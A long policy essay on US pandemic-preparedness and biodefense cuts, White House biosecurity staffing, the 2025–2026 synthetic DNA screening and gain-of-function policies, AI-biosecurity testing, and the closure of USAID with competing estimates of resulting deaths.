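The speed of the first COVID-19 vaccines is hard to reconcile with the claim that preparedness failed. *A rebuttal to NIH leadership's screed against pandemic preparedness* (Faust and Rasmussen, 2025) answers Bhattacharya and Memoli's essay almost line by line. Angela Rasmussen, a virologist, explains that NIH scientists could begin work on a vaccine on January 10, 2020 because the agency had already funded mRNA technology and research on related coronaviruses. After SARS appeared in 2003, researchers tested which of its proteins provoked a protective immune response. After MERS appeared in 2012, they developed an mRNA vaccine that reached human trials. The COVID-19 virus differed from both earlier viruses, as Bhattacharya and Memoli would expect, but scientists still knew which protein to target.

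The two NIH leaders are right that nobody can measure a vaccine's protection against a disease before people catch it. Rasmussen replies that researchers can test the vaccine's safety and the immune response it produces in advance, which leaves less to do in an emergency. She also points out that Memoli has tested a "universal" flu vaccine against several existing flu viruses, research that makes sense only if scientists can learn something about future viruses from known ones.

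This history supports research on virus families that have already infected people. It gives less support for collecting unknown viruses from wildlife, which Rasmussen defends mainly as a way to find and assess threats early. NIAID could therefore stop collecting viruses and still prepare vaccines in advance. But its new focus on diseases that Americans "currently face" could exclude the kind of research that included some of the most useful earlier work. In 2019 SARS had not spread for years and MERS had barely reached the United States, so research on either would have been hard to justify funding under that focus.

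Taubenberger and colleagues also judge NIAID by the American death rate, a standard that no research institute could meet. They wrote that its role lies in producing evidence, "not in setting policy". Deaths also depended on hospital care, government decisions and people's willingness to be vaccinated, so a high death rate does not show that the research failed.

### Whether the research could cause a pandemic

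Both sides accept that work with dangerous viruses carries some risk but disagree about how much. Bhattacharya and Memoli call laboratory leaks common. Rasmussen answers that biosafety failures are common but range from a torn protective suit to a real escape, and that natural infections from animals start far more outbreaks. She also writes that no laboratory leak has ever caused a pandemic. One possible exception is the flu strain that spread worldwide in 1977, which many scientists suspect came from a laboratory or vaccine trial.

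The dispute over the origin of COVID-19 makes the risk harder to judge. Rasmussen argues that all the existing evidence points to wild animals sold at a market in Wuhan. She co-wrote several of the main studies, so she knows the evidence well but also has a stake in how people judge it. Jeremy Faust considers a lab leak possible but sees no credible evidence for one. American intelligence agencies have reached different conclusions, mostly with low confidence. Bhattacharya and Memoli give no evidence in their essay that preparedness research caused the pandemic.

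Even if a laboratory was responsible, that would justify restricting certain experiments but not giving up biodefense. Taubenberger and colleagues themselves wrote that most infectious disease research poses no catastrophic threat. Research on treatments for radiation exposure cannot start a pandemic.

The federal advisory board on biosecurity had 5 of its 25 voting seats filled in February 2026 and had not met since November 2024, according to Infection Control Today (2026). One would expect an administration worried about risky experiments to keep this expert oversight in place.

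### Whether healthier people need less preparedness

Healthier people are generally more likely to survive an infection. Powers said at a public event in January 2026 that one way for people to prepare was to eat better and exercise. Nahid Bhadelia, who directs Boston University's Center on Emerging Infectious Diseases, agreed that health matters and that chronic illness makes a pandemic more dangerous, but she objected to treating health and preparedness as alternatives.

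Sweden is weak evidence that general health can replace vaccines and drugs. It is one country, and it differs from the United States in its health system and in many other ways. Bhattacharya and Memoli chose a period that includes four years in which COVID-19 vaccines were available, so Sweden's low death rate partly reflects the kind of medical countermeasure they doubt. They themselves credit good metabolic health with only part of that low rate.

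Reducing obesity or diabetes across a country takes many years, while a new virus can spread within weeks. Good general health protects even less against a biological attack, because an attacker could choose a pathogen, such as smallpox, that kills many healthy people. The 1918 flu, whose virus Taubenberger helped reconstruct, also killed many healthy young adults.

### Whether one outlook explains both decisions

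None of these texts uses the AI threat to justify a health cut, or savings in public health to justify AI testing. HHS and the NIH leaders do not mention AI when defending their decisions, and the AI plan's biosecurity passages and Lutnick's announcement do not discuss health budgets. The closest any official came to describing a trade-off was a general remark in *Advancing NIH's Mission Through a Unified Strategy*, where NIH director Bhattacharya calls taxpayer dollars "a finite resource" to explain why NIH sets priorities for its own research.

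A single view of government that puts security threats ahead of ordinary disease could explain only some of these decisions. It fits the AI plan, which emphasizes adversaries and malicious customers, and Trump's call to enforce the weapons treaty. It does not fit the choice by NIAID's leaders to cut biodefense and protect research on allergies, or BARDA's mRNA decision, which also cut biodefense work.

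The NIH leaders' reasoning could even count against AI-biology testing. They wanted to stop spending money on hypothetical pathogens and focus on diseases people already have. An AI-assisted biological attack is also hypothetical, and testing models for that risk is a form of preparedness. Lutnick avoided this difficulty by calling biosecurity a "demonstrable" risk, but the NIH leaders could have said the same of pandemics, which have happened repeatedly.

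Fear of man-made pathogens is a more plausible shared reason. Trump blamed COVID-19 on reckless experiments, and Bhattacharya and Memoli suspected the same cause. Hopkins notes that the AI plan's rules for DNA suppliers mirror provisions in the May 2025 research order, which Taubenberger and colleagues promised NIAID would follow. The same fear therefore supported both stricter synthesis screening and an end to some pathogen research.

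Fear of man-made pathogens explains only a small part of the health cuts. It is a good reason to restrict dangerous experiments, but also to want disease investigators, new vaccines and antiviral drugs in case prevention fails. It does not explain laying off CDC staff or moving research money toward allergies.

Lutnick and the NIH leaders were also hostile to their predecessors. He attacked regulation imposed in the name of security, and they attacked lockdowns and mandates. This hostility is too general to explain the decisions, because it led to opposite results. Lutnick kept and renamed the testing program he had inherited, while the NIH leaders abandoned biodefense as a priority.

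### What official reasons can hide

The NIH leaders published their essay arguing in detail against preparedness in November 2025, after many of the cuts had happened. HHS had ended the antiviral centers in March and laid off staff in April. The president's 2026 budget request would have cut NIAID by 36.4%. NIAID explained the reduction to Congress by citing the administration's "fiscal policy goals" and spread it across all its research areas. The essay may describe what officials had believed all along, or it may have given them a scientific reason for cuts they had already made.

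Resentment over COVID-19 may also have influenced the decisions. Trump and other Republicans targeted Anthony Fauci, who led NIAID for 38 years, over pandemic restrictions that neither he nor the institute had set. *Trump administration ousts top NIH infectious disease leaders*, a May 2026 *Nature* report in *Scientific American*, found that scientists in eight of NIAID's ten top posts had lost their positions since Trump's return. All but one had worked under Fauci. Bhattacharya described HIV, biodefense and pandemic preparedness as Fauci's legacy. This suggests that rejecting Fauci's record was part of the reason for the new priorities, though it doesn't make Bhattacharya's scientific arguments wrong.

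Official statements about AI can mislead in a different way. Lutnick's attack on regulation may have made it easier to keep an institute that the Biden administration had created. If so, his stated reasons understate how much the two administrations agreed about testing. White House officials could also have privately weighed AI against public health without saying so in any published text.

The published reasons are therefore modest evidence against a broad link between the AI-biosecurity programs and the cuts. They support a narrower link, a shared fear of man-made pathogens. That fear helps explain the limits on risky research but not the wider cuts to public health.

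## Biosecurity staff and overdue rules at the White House

In 2025 the White House lost most of the officials who prepare for AI-assisted attacks. It also set aside two of Biden's biosecurity policies and did not replace either until the second half of 2026. A government that gave up ordinary disease control to concentrate on AI-assisted attacks would presumably have kept those officials and hurried to finish the rules meant to prevent such attacks.

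### The biosecurity team

White House biosecurity staff coordinate the agencies that deal with biological threats and advise the president on which alarms to take seriously. Panjabi, who led this work under Biden, describes a 2023 case in which H5N1 bird flu infected a man in a Cambodian village and killed his daughter. His team had decided beforehand that sustained spread between people would signal a pandemic. Working with health officials, they compared data from nearby emergency rooms with data from earlier years and found no unexpected rise, so he advised against alerting the president. If the virus had been spreading, the government would have had to commit billions of dollars to vaccines and treatments within days. The job takes few people, but they need expertise and disease data collected by others.

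At the end of Biden's term, as many as 30 people at the White House worked on biological security, according to a *Washington Post* article that The Philadelphia Inquirer carried in August 2026. The figure probably includes the staff of the pandemic office, so adding that office's headcount to it would count some people twice.

Most of what the *Post* reports about the team's decline comes from four former officials, who withheld their names for fear of professional retaliation. All four said the team shrank rapidly after Trump returned. Three said that at times nobody at the White House worked solely on biosecurity. Two said the White House had closed a health security unit in the National Security Council, the president's staff for foreign and security policy. The *Post* also reports that reorganizations broke up the parts of Homeland Security and the Office of the Director of National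 Intelligence responsible for biological threats, but the source of that information is unclear.

The *Post* states as fact that the pandemic office was emptied. The office came back in the spring of 2026, as Ebola spread in Africa.

According to three of the former officials, a small and changing group filled in for the old team. It included a junior fellow without a security clearance, a part-time worker from RAND, two CIA employees who knew little about biosecurity, and an Air Force doctor who had previously advised the White House's medical staff. Part of a biosecurity adviser's job is to judge intelligence about foreign weapons programs, which someone without a clearance cannot read.

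A White House official told the *Post* that the administration's commitment to dealing with AI and biological risks was "clear and ongoing" and pointed to the 2025 AI Action Plan. The official also called Biden's screening policy inadequate and technically limited, despite the number of people who had worked on it. The official did not address the questions about staffing.

That silence doesn't confirm the former officials' account. But three of the four served under both Biden and Trump, so party loyalty alone is unlikely to explain their criticism. Friedrichs, who ran the pandemic office under Biden, said under his own name that the cuts "unquestionably" left the country less prepared, though he has an obvious interest in the office he built.

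Some of the loss would have happened anyway, because many White House staff leave when the president changes. A scientist who worked on biotechnology for the first Trump administration and for Biden told the *Post* that every transition interrupts work, but that this one was very disruptive for biosecurity. More unusually, the White House had still not rebuilt the team more than a year after Trump took office.

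### How synthesis screening works

The team's work included a synthetic DNA rule that many specialists consider a basic part of the country's defenses. Stewart's *AI and synthetic DNA could be a lethal combination* recounts that scientists synthesized poliovirus in 2002 and recreated horsepox, a relative of smallpox, in 2017. Companies now sell custom DNA by mail order. Synthesis screening checks orders at the point where a computer design becomes physical material, so it can stop a buyer whether the design came from a chatbot or a textbook.

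A supplier that screens orders compares each sequence with those of known dangerous pathogens and toxins, and checks that the customer has a legitimate use for it. ASPR's *Synthetic Nucleic Acid Screening* describes federal guidance under which everyone involved in transferring a dangerous sequence should keep records. The guidance recommends similar checks for benchtop synthesizers, which make DNA in the buyer's own laboratory.

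Most suppliers belong to an industry consortium that commits them to screening, but membership is voluntary. Besides split orders, Stewart points out that software that compares orders with known pathogens can miss altered or newly designed ones. It also produces many false alarms, which people must review at some expense.

AI design tools make it harder to detect dangerous sequences by their resemblance to known ones. In October 2025, Microsoft researchers described using AI to create digital versions of thousands of toxins that existing screening did not catch, and then patching the gaps. Their work shows that screening can improve once someone finds a weakness, but it has to keep improving as the design tools do.

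### Two policies displaced by one order

The federal screening requirement began with Biden's 2023 order on AI, which led to the *Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* (2024) from the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP). Researchers with federal life sciences funding would have to buy synthetic DNA, RNA and benchtop synthesis machines from suppliers that followed the framework. Parts of it took effect on April 26, 2025, according to the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security's *Understanding and Implementing Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening Policies in the US*. Suppliers were to check every stretch of 200 nucleotides, the letters of the genetic code. The center's compliance guidance (2025) lists further changes due on October 13, 2026.

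Nine days after the first parts of the framework took effect, Trump signed an executive order, *Improving the Safety and Security of Biological Research* (2025), that gave officials 90 days to revise or replace it. In the accompanying fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Achieves Improved Safety and Security of Biological Research* (2025), the White House called the framework inadequate because it relied on self-reporting.

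Outside specialists shared that criticism. Weathers (2025), in *Recommendations to OSTP for Gene Synthesis Screening Framework*, written for Americans for Responsible Innovation, argued that letting suppliers vouch for themselves had left dangerous gaps. He wanted independent auditors to place test orders for dangerous sequences and see which suppliers caught them. Such audits take longer to design than a system that relies on suppliers' own assurances, which may explain some of the delay.

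The order also set aside a policy on research that could make pathogens more dangerous. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety*, that policy was due to take effect on May 6, 2025, the day after Trump signed the order, and research institutions had already prepared for it. Officials had 120 days to write a replacement.

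| What the May 2025 order required | Deadline | Outcome by mid-November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Revised screening framework | August 3, 2025 | Issued November 5, 2026 |
| New policy on dangerous pathogen research | September 2, 2025 | Issued July 2026 |
| Strategy for research without federal funding, and a proposal for any new laws it needed | November 1, 2025 | No screening requirement for privately funded buyers |

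The two delays had different effects. The order suspended federally funded "dangerous gain-of-function research" until a new policy was ready, so the delay in issuing that policy restricted scientists more than it exposed the public to risk. NIH told researchers in its *News & Announcements* that the order paused such work and superseded the agency's earlier plans.

The delay left the screening safeguard in doubt. The order did not immediately cancel the 2024 framework, but officials had publicly called it a failure, and universities had little reason to build compliance systems around rules that were about to change. In September 2026, ASPR's official web page, *2024 OSTP Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*, still carried a notice that a replacement was coming. Suppliers could keep screening voluntarily in the meantime.

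The order's stated purpose is to stop risky experiments and American funding of them in countries such as China, and it does not mention AI. It came from a fear of man-made pathogens that Trump and the NIH leaders shared, and it stalled an AI-biosecurity rule even though it was aimed at laboratory research. Understaffing may also have slowed the replacement. One of the former officials told the *Post* that the White House had "kneecapped" its own ability to make lasting policy, but no public document shows how much of the delay was due to a lack of staff.

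### The pathogen-research policy of July 2026

The order defines dangerous gain-of-function research as work that makes an infectious agent or toxin more harmful or more transmissible, could have significant consequences for society, and falls into at least one of seven categories. These include helping a pathogen resist treatment, changing which species it infects, and reconstructing an extinct pathogen. Institutions that break the rules can lose their current federal funding and be barred from new life sciences grants for up to five years.

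The new policy came out about ten months late. In a *Wall Street Journal* article, Bhattacharya gave three principles behind it: some research is too risky to pursue, people throughout biomedical research must watch for risks, and scientists, institutions and funders must be accountable for reporting them. Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026) quotes his summary.

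According to the Congressional Research Service, the policy applies when researchers plan to create or modify a dangerous agent that came out of computer-based work. It does not prohibit purely computational research, including the development of AI models that could design new pathogens, unless an entity of concern, such as one in a country of concern, takes part.

Some scientists who support tighter regulation found the policy's wording too vague. The epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch said that officials could apply it in ways ranging "from too permissive to too restrictive", according to a *Science* report excerpted in the Society of Environmental Journalists' *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews*. Gigi Gronvall thought the policy was meant to discourage infectious disease research of all kinds. If she is right, it could weaken defenses against a biological attack,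 because that research also produces vaccines and treatments.

### The screening policy of November 2026

The replacement for the screening framework arrived 15 months late and is stricter than the original. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*, from the Nuclear Threat Initiative, describes its main terms:

- Anyone with federal life sciences funding must buy synthetic DNA, RNA and benchtop machines from certified suppliers.
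- Suppliers must check every order of 50 or more nucleotides with screening software that NIST has verified. They must also verify customers and keep records for at least eight years.
- The screening services must report flagged orders directly to federal authorities such as the FBI.
- A new benchtop machine must refuse any job that verified software has not authorized, with limited exceptions for offline use.
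- NIST will test suppliers and their software by trying to get dangerous orders past them.

A researcher's violation can count against the whole institution, which gives universities a strong reason to enforce the rules. The requirements take effect in stages and apply in full from October 2027, nearly two and a half years after Trump ordered the revision.

*美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026), a Chinese account of reporting in *Science*, includes reactions from American specialists. Drew Endy of Stanford regarded the move from voluntary to verified screening as real progress. Kevin Esvelt of MIT also welcomed it but warned that a buyer could still order many fragments shorter than 50 nucleotides from different companies and join them together. Gronvall noted that the rules for benchtop machines cover only new ones. The policy encourages, but does not require, manufacturers to buy back or exchange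 older machines.

The policy's largest gap is that it doesn't cover privately funded laboratories, companies and individuals, and someone planning an attack is unlikely to seek federal funding. Suppliers with both federal and private customers may find it simpler to screen everyone, but they don't have to, and a supplier with only private customers can save money by skipping the checks. Weathers expected this incentive to grow, because as DNA gets cheaper to make, screening accounts for a larger share of a supplier's costs.

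Foreign suppliers are a related problem because, as Gronvall objected, the policy applies only in the United States. Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, is more hopeful that American requirements could spread abroad, because foreign companies want to sell to American customers. That would help only with companies that value the American market enough to pay for screening.

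NIST may not have the money for its part, because its duties depend on available funding and the policy came without enough new money to pay for them. Endy doubted that the agency could count on funds for so much work in so little time. In 2025 Weathers had advised the White House to find the money within NIST's existing budget, which would be quick but would leave less for the agency's other programs. Screening could then compete with CAISI for funding.

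Only Congress can extend the screening requirement to the whole market, and support for doing so is unusually broad. In June 2026, the open letter *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (Foundation for American Innovation, 2026) called on legislators to make screening mandatory. The heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI signed it, along with scientists and DNA manufacturers.

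The bills have made little progress. Panjabi wrote in October that a bipartisan Senate bill, apparently S. 3741, had not moved since January. A House bill, H.R. 10197, dates from August 31 and went to the Energy and Commerce Committee, according to *H.R. 10197 (119th)* (2026) from PolicySoup, a legislative tracker. In mid-November the Nuclear Threat Initiative urged the sponsors to combine the two bills and aim for a law early in the next Congress. Unpassed bills expire when the current Congress ends in January 2027, so the sponsors would have to reintroduce them.

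### Whether AI fears are bringing capacity back

In the summer of 2025, OpenAI concluded that its models were close to what it calls a "high" level of biological capability, briefed the administration and hosted more than 50 government experts at its headquarters. The White House did not rebuild its own biosecurity team until 2026, and its attitude to AI oversight changed only that spring, when models' hacking abilities alarmed officials.

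By August there were signs of more interest in biology. A person familiar with the meetings told the *Post* that OpenAI, the White House and half a dozen agencies had recently held a series of briefings on biological risk. *Politico* reported that the White House was starting an initiative with its cybersecurity office and a senior HHS official. The AI Action Plan had not named HHS or any other health agency in its passages on biosecurity and model testing. The Pentagon is also using AI to develop defenses against pandemics and biological warfare, with help from the former health official who led Operation Warp Speed, the first Trump administration's COVID-19 vaccine program.

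OpenAI wants to give officials access to Rosalind, a version of its model for biological defense. A government with few specialists of its own could find such a tool useful, but it would also have trouble judging advice from the company that offers it.

On September 29, Trump and six AI companies signed a voluntary accord on "super intelligence" that covers internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summarizes the message to the companies as "press ahead and police yourselves". The companies agree to control biosecurity risks, among others, but Panjabi points out that they largely decide what the safeguards should be and when a danger is serious enough to act on.

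Panjabi would prefer the method he used for bird flu, in which officials choose the warning signs and the response in advance. One sign is someone without advanced training using AI to solve laboratory problems that used to need an expert. Another is an order for a dangerous sequence that an AI system designed. The third is proof that AI has greatly reduced the hands-on experience such work requires. In response, he wants independent testing of models before release, ways to trace AI-generated designs, and wider screening. The November policy could help the government notice the second sign, since screening services must report flagged orders, but officials would still need enough biological knowledge to interpret the reports.

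AI was the main reason for the accord and the OpenAI briefings. It also added to the pressure for screening, though concern about laboratory research led to the order behind the November policy. The pandemic office returned during an Ebola outbreak. So far, fear of AI has done more to produce meetings, promises and rules than to restore the staff who left. The Atlantic Council's *How the White House can get ahead of the next biological threat* (2026), published on September 2, still urged Trump to restore White House capacity. Gronvall considers screening necessary but also wants more money for vaccine development and hospital preparedness, because they help whether an outbreak is natural or deliberate.

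The staffing losses and the stalled screening rule are fairly strong evidence against a simple trade of public health for AI biosecurity, because the administration weakened both in 2025. It may still have preferred testing models to other biosecurity work, since CAISI survived and the White House team did not. If each of the 30 positions cost $200,000 a year, the team would have cost about $6 million, and CAISI's budget is large enough for a swap of that size. But no known record connects the two budgets, and the order that stalled the screening rule concerned laboratory research, not funding for AI tests.

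## Global health aid and estimates of the deaths its loss causes

In 2025 the United States closed USAID, which had delivered most American foreign aid, and several other donors cut their aid. *Evaluating the impact of two decades of USAID interventions* (Cavalcanti, de Sales and colleagues, 2025), published in *The Lancet*, projected that ending USAID's funding would cause about 14 million extra deaths by 2030. American spending has since fallen much less than the study assumed, and HIV treatment has held up better than many people feared. Emergency aid and disease prevention have suffered more.

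### How the United States withdrew

On January 20, 2025, his first day back in office, Trump suspended most foreign aid. A stop-work order four days later halted existing programs, including PEPFAR, which supports HIV treatment and prevention in 55 countries. Waivers soon let some HIV treatment resume. On March 10 the administration announced that it was canceling 83% of USAID's programs. Kenny and Collinson (2026), in *U.S. Foreign Assistance*, estimate that this removed about $13 billion in aid almost immediately. Nearly all of USAID's 10,000 employees lost their jobs, as did up to 280,000 people working under contract. The agency closed on July 1, although it still exists in law, and the State Department took over its remaining work.

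The 83% figure is a share of programs, not money. The Center for Global Development, a Washington think tank, found that USAID's spending fell by 23% in fiscal year 2025 and its commitments to future spending by 43%. That fiscal year began more than three months before the freeze, so the drop might be larger over a full year under the new policy. But officials reversed some cancellations, partly under pressure from Congress, and ending a contract early can be expensive.

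In July 2025 Congress passed a rescission of almost $8 billion in foreign aid but spared $400 million for PEPFAR, according to *Consequences of United States funding suspensions on community‐led HIV services*. The Center for Global Development (2025) calculates that the year's rescissions may have exceeded $10 billion, with only about $500 million taken from the $10 billion global health account. That total probably includes money that the White House asked Congress in late August to cancel, too late for a vote before the money expired. The Supreme Court let the administration withhold this money while a lawsuit continued, so a president can sometimes cancel funding in practice without a new law.

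The administration also stopped supporting two international health bodies. On his first day back in office, Trump ordered the United States to withdraw from the WHO, citing its handling of COVID-19, political influence over it and the size of American payments. The withdrawal took effect a year later. In June 2025 Kennedy said the United States would stop funding Gavi, which he accused of neglecting vaccine safety. Gavi rejected the accusation.

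Congress kept much more of the program than the administration wanted. Think Global Health's *One Year Post-USAID, Global Health Funding Stuck in Limbo* reports that the bipartisan foreign aid bill for fiscal year 2026 contained $50 billion, 16% less than the year before. The bill included $9.4 billion for global health, with $5.8 billion of that for HIV programs and $300 million for Gavi, despite Kennedy's announcement. Kenny and Collinson write that Congress has budgeted for a program with much of the scale and breadth of 2024.

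*Health Aid Cuts in Secret Trump Deals Will Inflict 'Preventable' Death, Disease*, an August 2026 article from the progressive news site Common Dreams, described a report that the administration was underspending global health money by billions of dollars. The State Department now runs global health programs with far fewer specialists than USAID had, so some of the underspending may come from a lack of staff rather than a decision to withhold money.

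### The case for ending aid

When USAID closed, Secretary of State Marco Rubio said the United States was abandoning a charity-based model of aid. *More Than 14 Million Will Die Following U.S. Foreign Aid Cuts* reports that he promised to favor countries that had shown "both the ability and willingness to help themselves" and to spend money where it would attract private investment.

The White House gave a narrower reason in its 2026 budget request, which would have ended programs that "do not make Americans safer". Its examples were family planning, neglected tropical diseases and nonemergency nutrition, according to the Pandora Report, a biodefense newsletter. The request would also have refocused CDC on outbreaks and eliminated its Global Health Center. The newsletter called this combination nonsensical because outbreaks that reach Americans often begin abroad.

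In September 2025 the State Department published the America First Global Health Strategy, its plan for future health aid. Officials proposed agreements in which other governments gradually take over the cost of health programs, while American money goes mainly to medicines and front-line health workers. They also kept outbreak detection abroad as a goal, arguing that it protects Americans. According to the Pandora Report (2025), observers thought the strategy overlooked conditions in the communities that had lost services.

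Some evidence supports the argument that aid lets governments put off paying for their own health systems. After the cuts, domestic HIV funding rose in several countries for the first time since the COVID-19 pandemic, Rigby reported for Reuters in June 2026. Nigeria's legislature quickly added $200 million to its health budget. But the Center for Global Development estimates that Nigeria may have lost about $500 million in American health aid, and it considers Nigeria's response exceptional among countries with similar incomes. According to *Global HIV response falters as reemergence looms* (2026), from UNAIDS, the UN agency for HIV and AIDS, many of the poorest African countries had relied on aid for more than 90% of their HIV programs.

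The case for self-reliance is therefore a better argument for a planned handover than for a sudden freeze. The freeze was also a poor way to save money. Shutting USAID down was estimated to cost up to $6 billion, according to press reports of internal State Department estimates.

### How much global health aid fell

The most widely quoted figures come from the Institute for Health Metrics and Evaluation (IHME), a research center at the University of Washington. In July 2025, IHME estimated that global health aid would fall to $39.1 billion that year (Devpolicy, *New and important research findings about global health financing*, 2025). That was 21% less than in 2024, mostly because American funding fell by 67%, or more than $9 billion (Think Global Health, 2025).

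These figures are partly a forecast, because IHME's *Funding for lifesaving global health programs forecasted to reach 15-year low* (2025) came out halfway through the year and included the proposed rescission and the end of Gavi funding in its estimates. In *The CommonHealth Live! on Financing Global Health in 2025*, a discussion at CSIS, a Washington think tank, an IHME researcher acknowledged that the team had struggled to keep up with the politics.

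American spending records show a smaller decline than the 67% that IHME estimated. The Center for Global Development found that health spending fell by $3.1 billion between fiscal years 2024 and 2025, and that new commitments fell by 33%. These records leave out some money that IHME counts and cover different months, so they do not prove that its estimate was wrong, but they are a reason not to quote it as a measured result.

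Foreign aid of all kinds from major donors fell by 23.1% in 2025, and five donors accounted for 96% of the decline, according to Health Policy Watch's *Record ODA Cuts*. The OECD, an organization of mostly rich countries, projects in *The latest 2026 ODA projections* (2026) that health aid given directly by governments will fall by 29% to 46% between 2024 and 2026, or by $5 billion to $8 billion. The largest percentage cuts are to malaria (60%) and tuberculosis (57%). In 2026 the largest drop in health aid came from Britain rather than the United States, according to Think Global Health's *The State of Global Health Funding* (2026).

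### How the mortality models work

Every estimate of deaths from aid cuts compares the deaths expected if aid continues with those expected if it falls. Only one of these scenarios can happen, so researchers must model the other, called the counterfactual. They need to know how many deaths a given amount of aid prevents, how much aid is lost, and how much of the loss others replace. Past data can help estimate the first, but the other two are predictions about what governments will do.

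Cavalcanti and colleagues first examined 133 low- and middle-income countries from 2001 to 2021. They sorted each country's annual USAID funding into four levels, from less than $2 per person to more than $7. They used a regression, a statistical method for separating the influence of several factors, to test whether a country's death rate was lower in years when it received more funding. The regression adjusts for fixed differences between countries, such as geography, and for changes in income, sanitation, health spending and other conditions.

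The highest level of USAID funding was associated with a death rate 15% lower than at the lowest level, after adjusting for age. The researchers applied results like this to every country and year, and estimated that USAID had prevented 91.8 million deaths over the 21 years. They ran the same test on deaths from injuries, which USAID should barely affect, and found no significant link. That makes it less likely that the method shows benefits where there are none.

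The forecast compared a scenario in which USAID funding stayed at its 2023 level with one in which it was cut by 83% in 2025 and to zero from 2026 to 2030. Each scenario was run 1,000 times with slightly different values. The scenario with cuts had 14.1 million more deaths, with a range from 8.5 million to 19.7 million, including 4.5 million among children under five. Neither scenario includes other donors or local governments replacing the lost funding. The range covers uncertainty about the effect of aid, but not the chance that Congress would keep funding it.

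The Center for Global Development uses a simpler method. It divides the money lost by the average cost of saving a life, which it puts at $3,457 for American health aid and $17,837 for humanitarian and food aid. Health spending in fiscal year 2025 was about $3.1 billion lower than in 2024:

$3.1 billion ÷ $3,457 per life ≈ 900,000 lives

A $1.9 billion drop in humanitarian spending adds about 109,000 deaths to the estimate, for a total of roughly one million. That total uses 2024 as its baseline, a year of unusually high health spending. Using 2023 instead roughly halves the total, to about 510,000.

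The method also assumes that every lost dollar would have saved as many lives as the average dollar. If officials keep funding HIV drugs and cut conferences, fewer people die than the formula predicts. If other funders replace 40% of the lost health money and spend it equally well, the estimate falls from 900,000 to 540,000. The center did not subtract any replacement funding, and it acknowledges that this may make its estimates too pessimistic.

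A third approach simulates how particular diseases spread and how treatment affects them. *Effects of reductions in US foreign assistance on HIV, tuberculosis, family planning* used six HIV models and assumed that all American funding ended and was not replaced. *Impact of two decades of humanitarian and development assistance* (2026) instead applied a regression to aid from all donors.

| Estimate | Aid assumed lost | Extra deaths |
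|---|---|---|
| Cavalcanti and colleagues | 83% of USAID funding in 2025, then all of it | 14.1 million by 2030 |
| *Effects of reductions in US foreign assistance on HIV, tuberculosis, family planning* | All US health aid | 4.1 million by 2030, from AIDS alone |
| *Impact of two decades of humanitarian and development assistance* | Aid from all donors, with current declines continuing | 9.4 million by 2030 |
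| The same study | Aid from all donors, with severe cuts | 22.6 million by 2030 |
| Center for Global Development, December 2025 | Fall in actual US spending | 0.5 to 1 million a year |
| The same estimate | Fall in new US commitments | 0.67 to 1.6 million a year |

These estimates overlap and cannot be added. The estimate of 9.4 million deaths from cuts by all donors is lower than the 14.1 million from USAID's closure because its milder scenario assumes that funding declines gradually rather than ending completely.

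### Criticisms of the 14 million figure

The scenario behind the *Lancet* projection did not happen. Cavalcanti and colleagues treated the administration's cancellation of 83% of programs as an 83% cut in funding, but USAID's spending fell by 23% in fiscal year 2025. They also assumed no USAID funding at all from 2026, whereas Congress approved billions of dollars for the same kinds of work through other agencies. They called their scenario a worst case and said they were not trying to forecast the exact number of deaths, but many news reports left out that qualification.

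Other critics doubt the estimate of past benefits behind the projection. In *Did USAID Really Save 90 Million Lives?*, published in the libertarian magazine Reason, Aaron Brown calculates that 79 million more people would have died between 2001 and 2021 if the world's death rate had stayed at its 2001 level. He considers it absurd to credit one agency with saving more lives than that.

This comparison is weaker than it looks because the world's population aged over those years, which raises the death rate even when people of every age are healthier. Without aid, death rates in some countries would probably have risen, especially from AIDS, so aid could prevent more deaths than the overall decline suggests.

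Brown's criticisms of the regression are more persuasive. Countries that receive a lot of USAID money often receive money from other donors too, so the study may attribute to USAID what all the donors achieved. The study also adjusts for conditions such as piped water and health spending, which aid can change. Our World in Data's *Foreign aid from the United States saved millions of lives each year* (2025), which strongly supports aid, raises a similar concern. If a government spends less on health because donors are paying, adjusting for its spending hides that effect and makes aid look more valuable than it was.

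A blogger attempted a partial replication in *I tried reproducing that Lancet study about USAID cuts* and complained that the researchers had not shared their code. A much simpler version of the regression still linked more aid to fewer deaths, but the link was no longer statistically significant when the blogger set the funding levels separately for each year or used a different statistical model. A commenter replied that the simpler version left out all of the study's adjustments and was less able to detect a real effect. The exercise suggests that the result depends on technical choices but does not refute the original study.

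Our World in Data advises against relying on the *Lancet* paper alone. It draws on several kinds of evidence to estimate that American aid saved about three million lives a year, with a plausible range of two to four million. This gross figure includes some people whom another funder might have saved. On this evidence, ending all American aid with no replacement could plausibly cause more than two million deaths a year, as Cavalcanti and colleagues projected. The projection's assumption about how much aid would disappear is more doubtful than its estimate of how much good the aid did.

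### What has happened so far

HIV treatment has the best records, and they show a serious disruption followed by a partial recovery. Honermann, Grimsrud and colleagues (2026), in *The Impact of the United States Foreign Aid Freeze*, examined PEPFAR data from 31,628 clinics and community sites. They compared the last quarter of fiscal year 2024 with the last quarter of 2025 for treatment and, for most other services, the full years:

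- The number of people on treatment fell by 1.3%, to 20.1 million.
- HIV tests fell by 18%, or 14.7 million.
- The number of people starting PrEP, medicine that prevents infection, fell by 33%.
- The number of health workers serving patients fell by 24%, or 62,541.

PEPFAR's records also help explain the Center for Global Development's report that as many as 3.7 million people may have lost HIV treatment in early 2025. The recorded number of people on treatment fell by 3.5 million between the last quarter of 2024 and the first quarter of 2025. But almost 90% of that drop was at facilities that did not report in every quarter, most of them in South Africa. At facilities that always reported, the drop was about 2%. Some patients at the other facilities surely missed treatment, but much of the apparent loss may have been due to missing reports.

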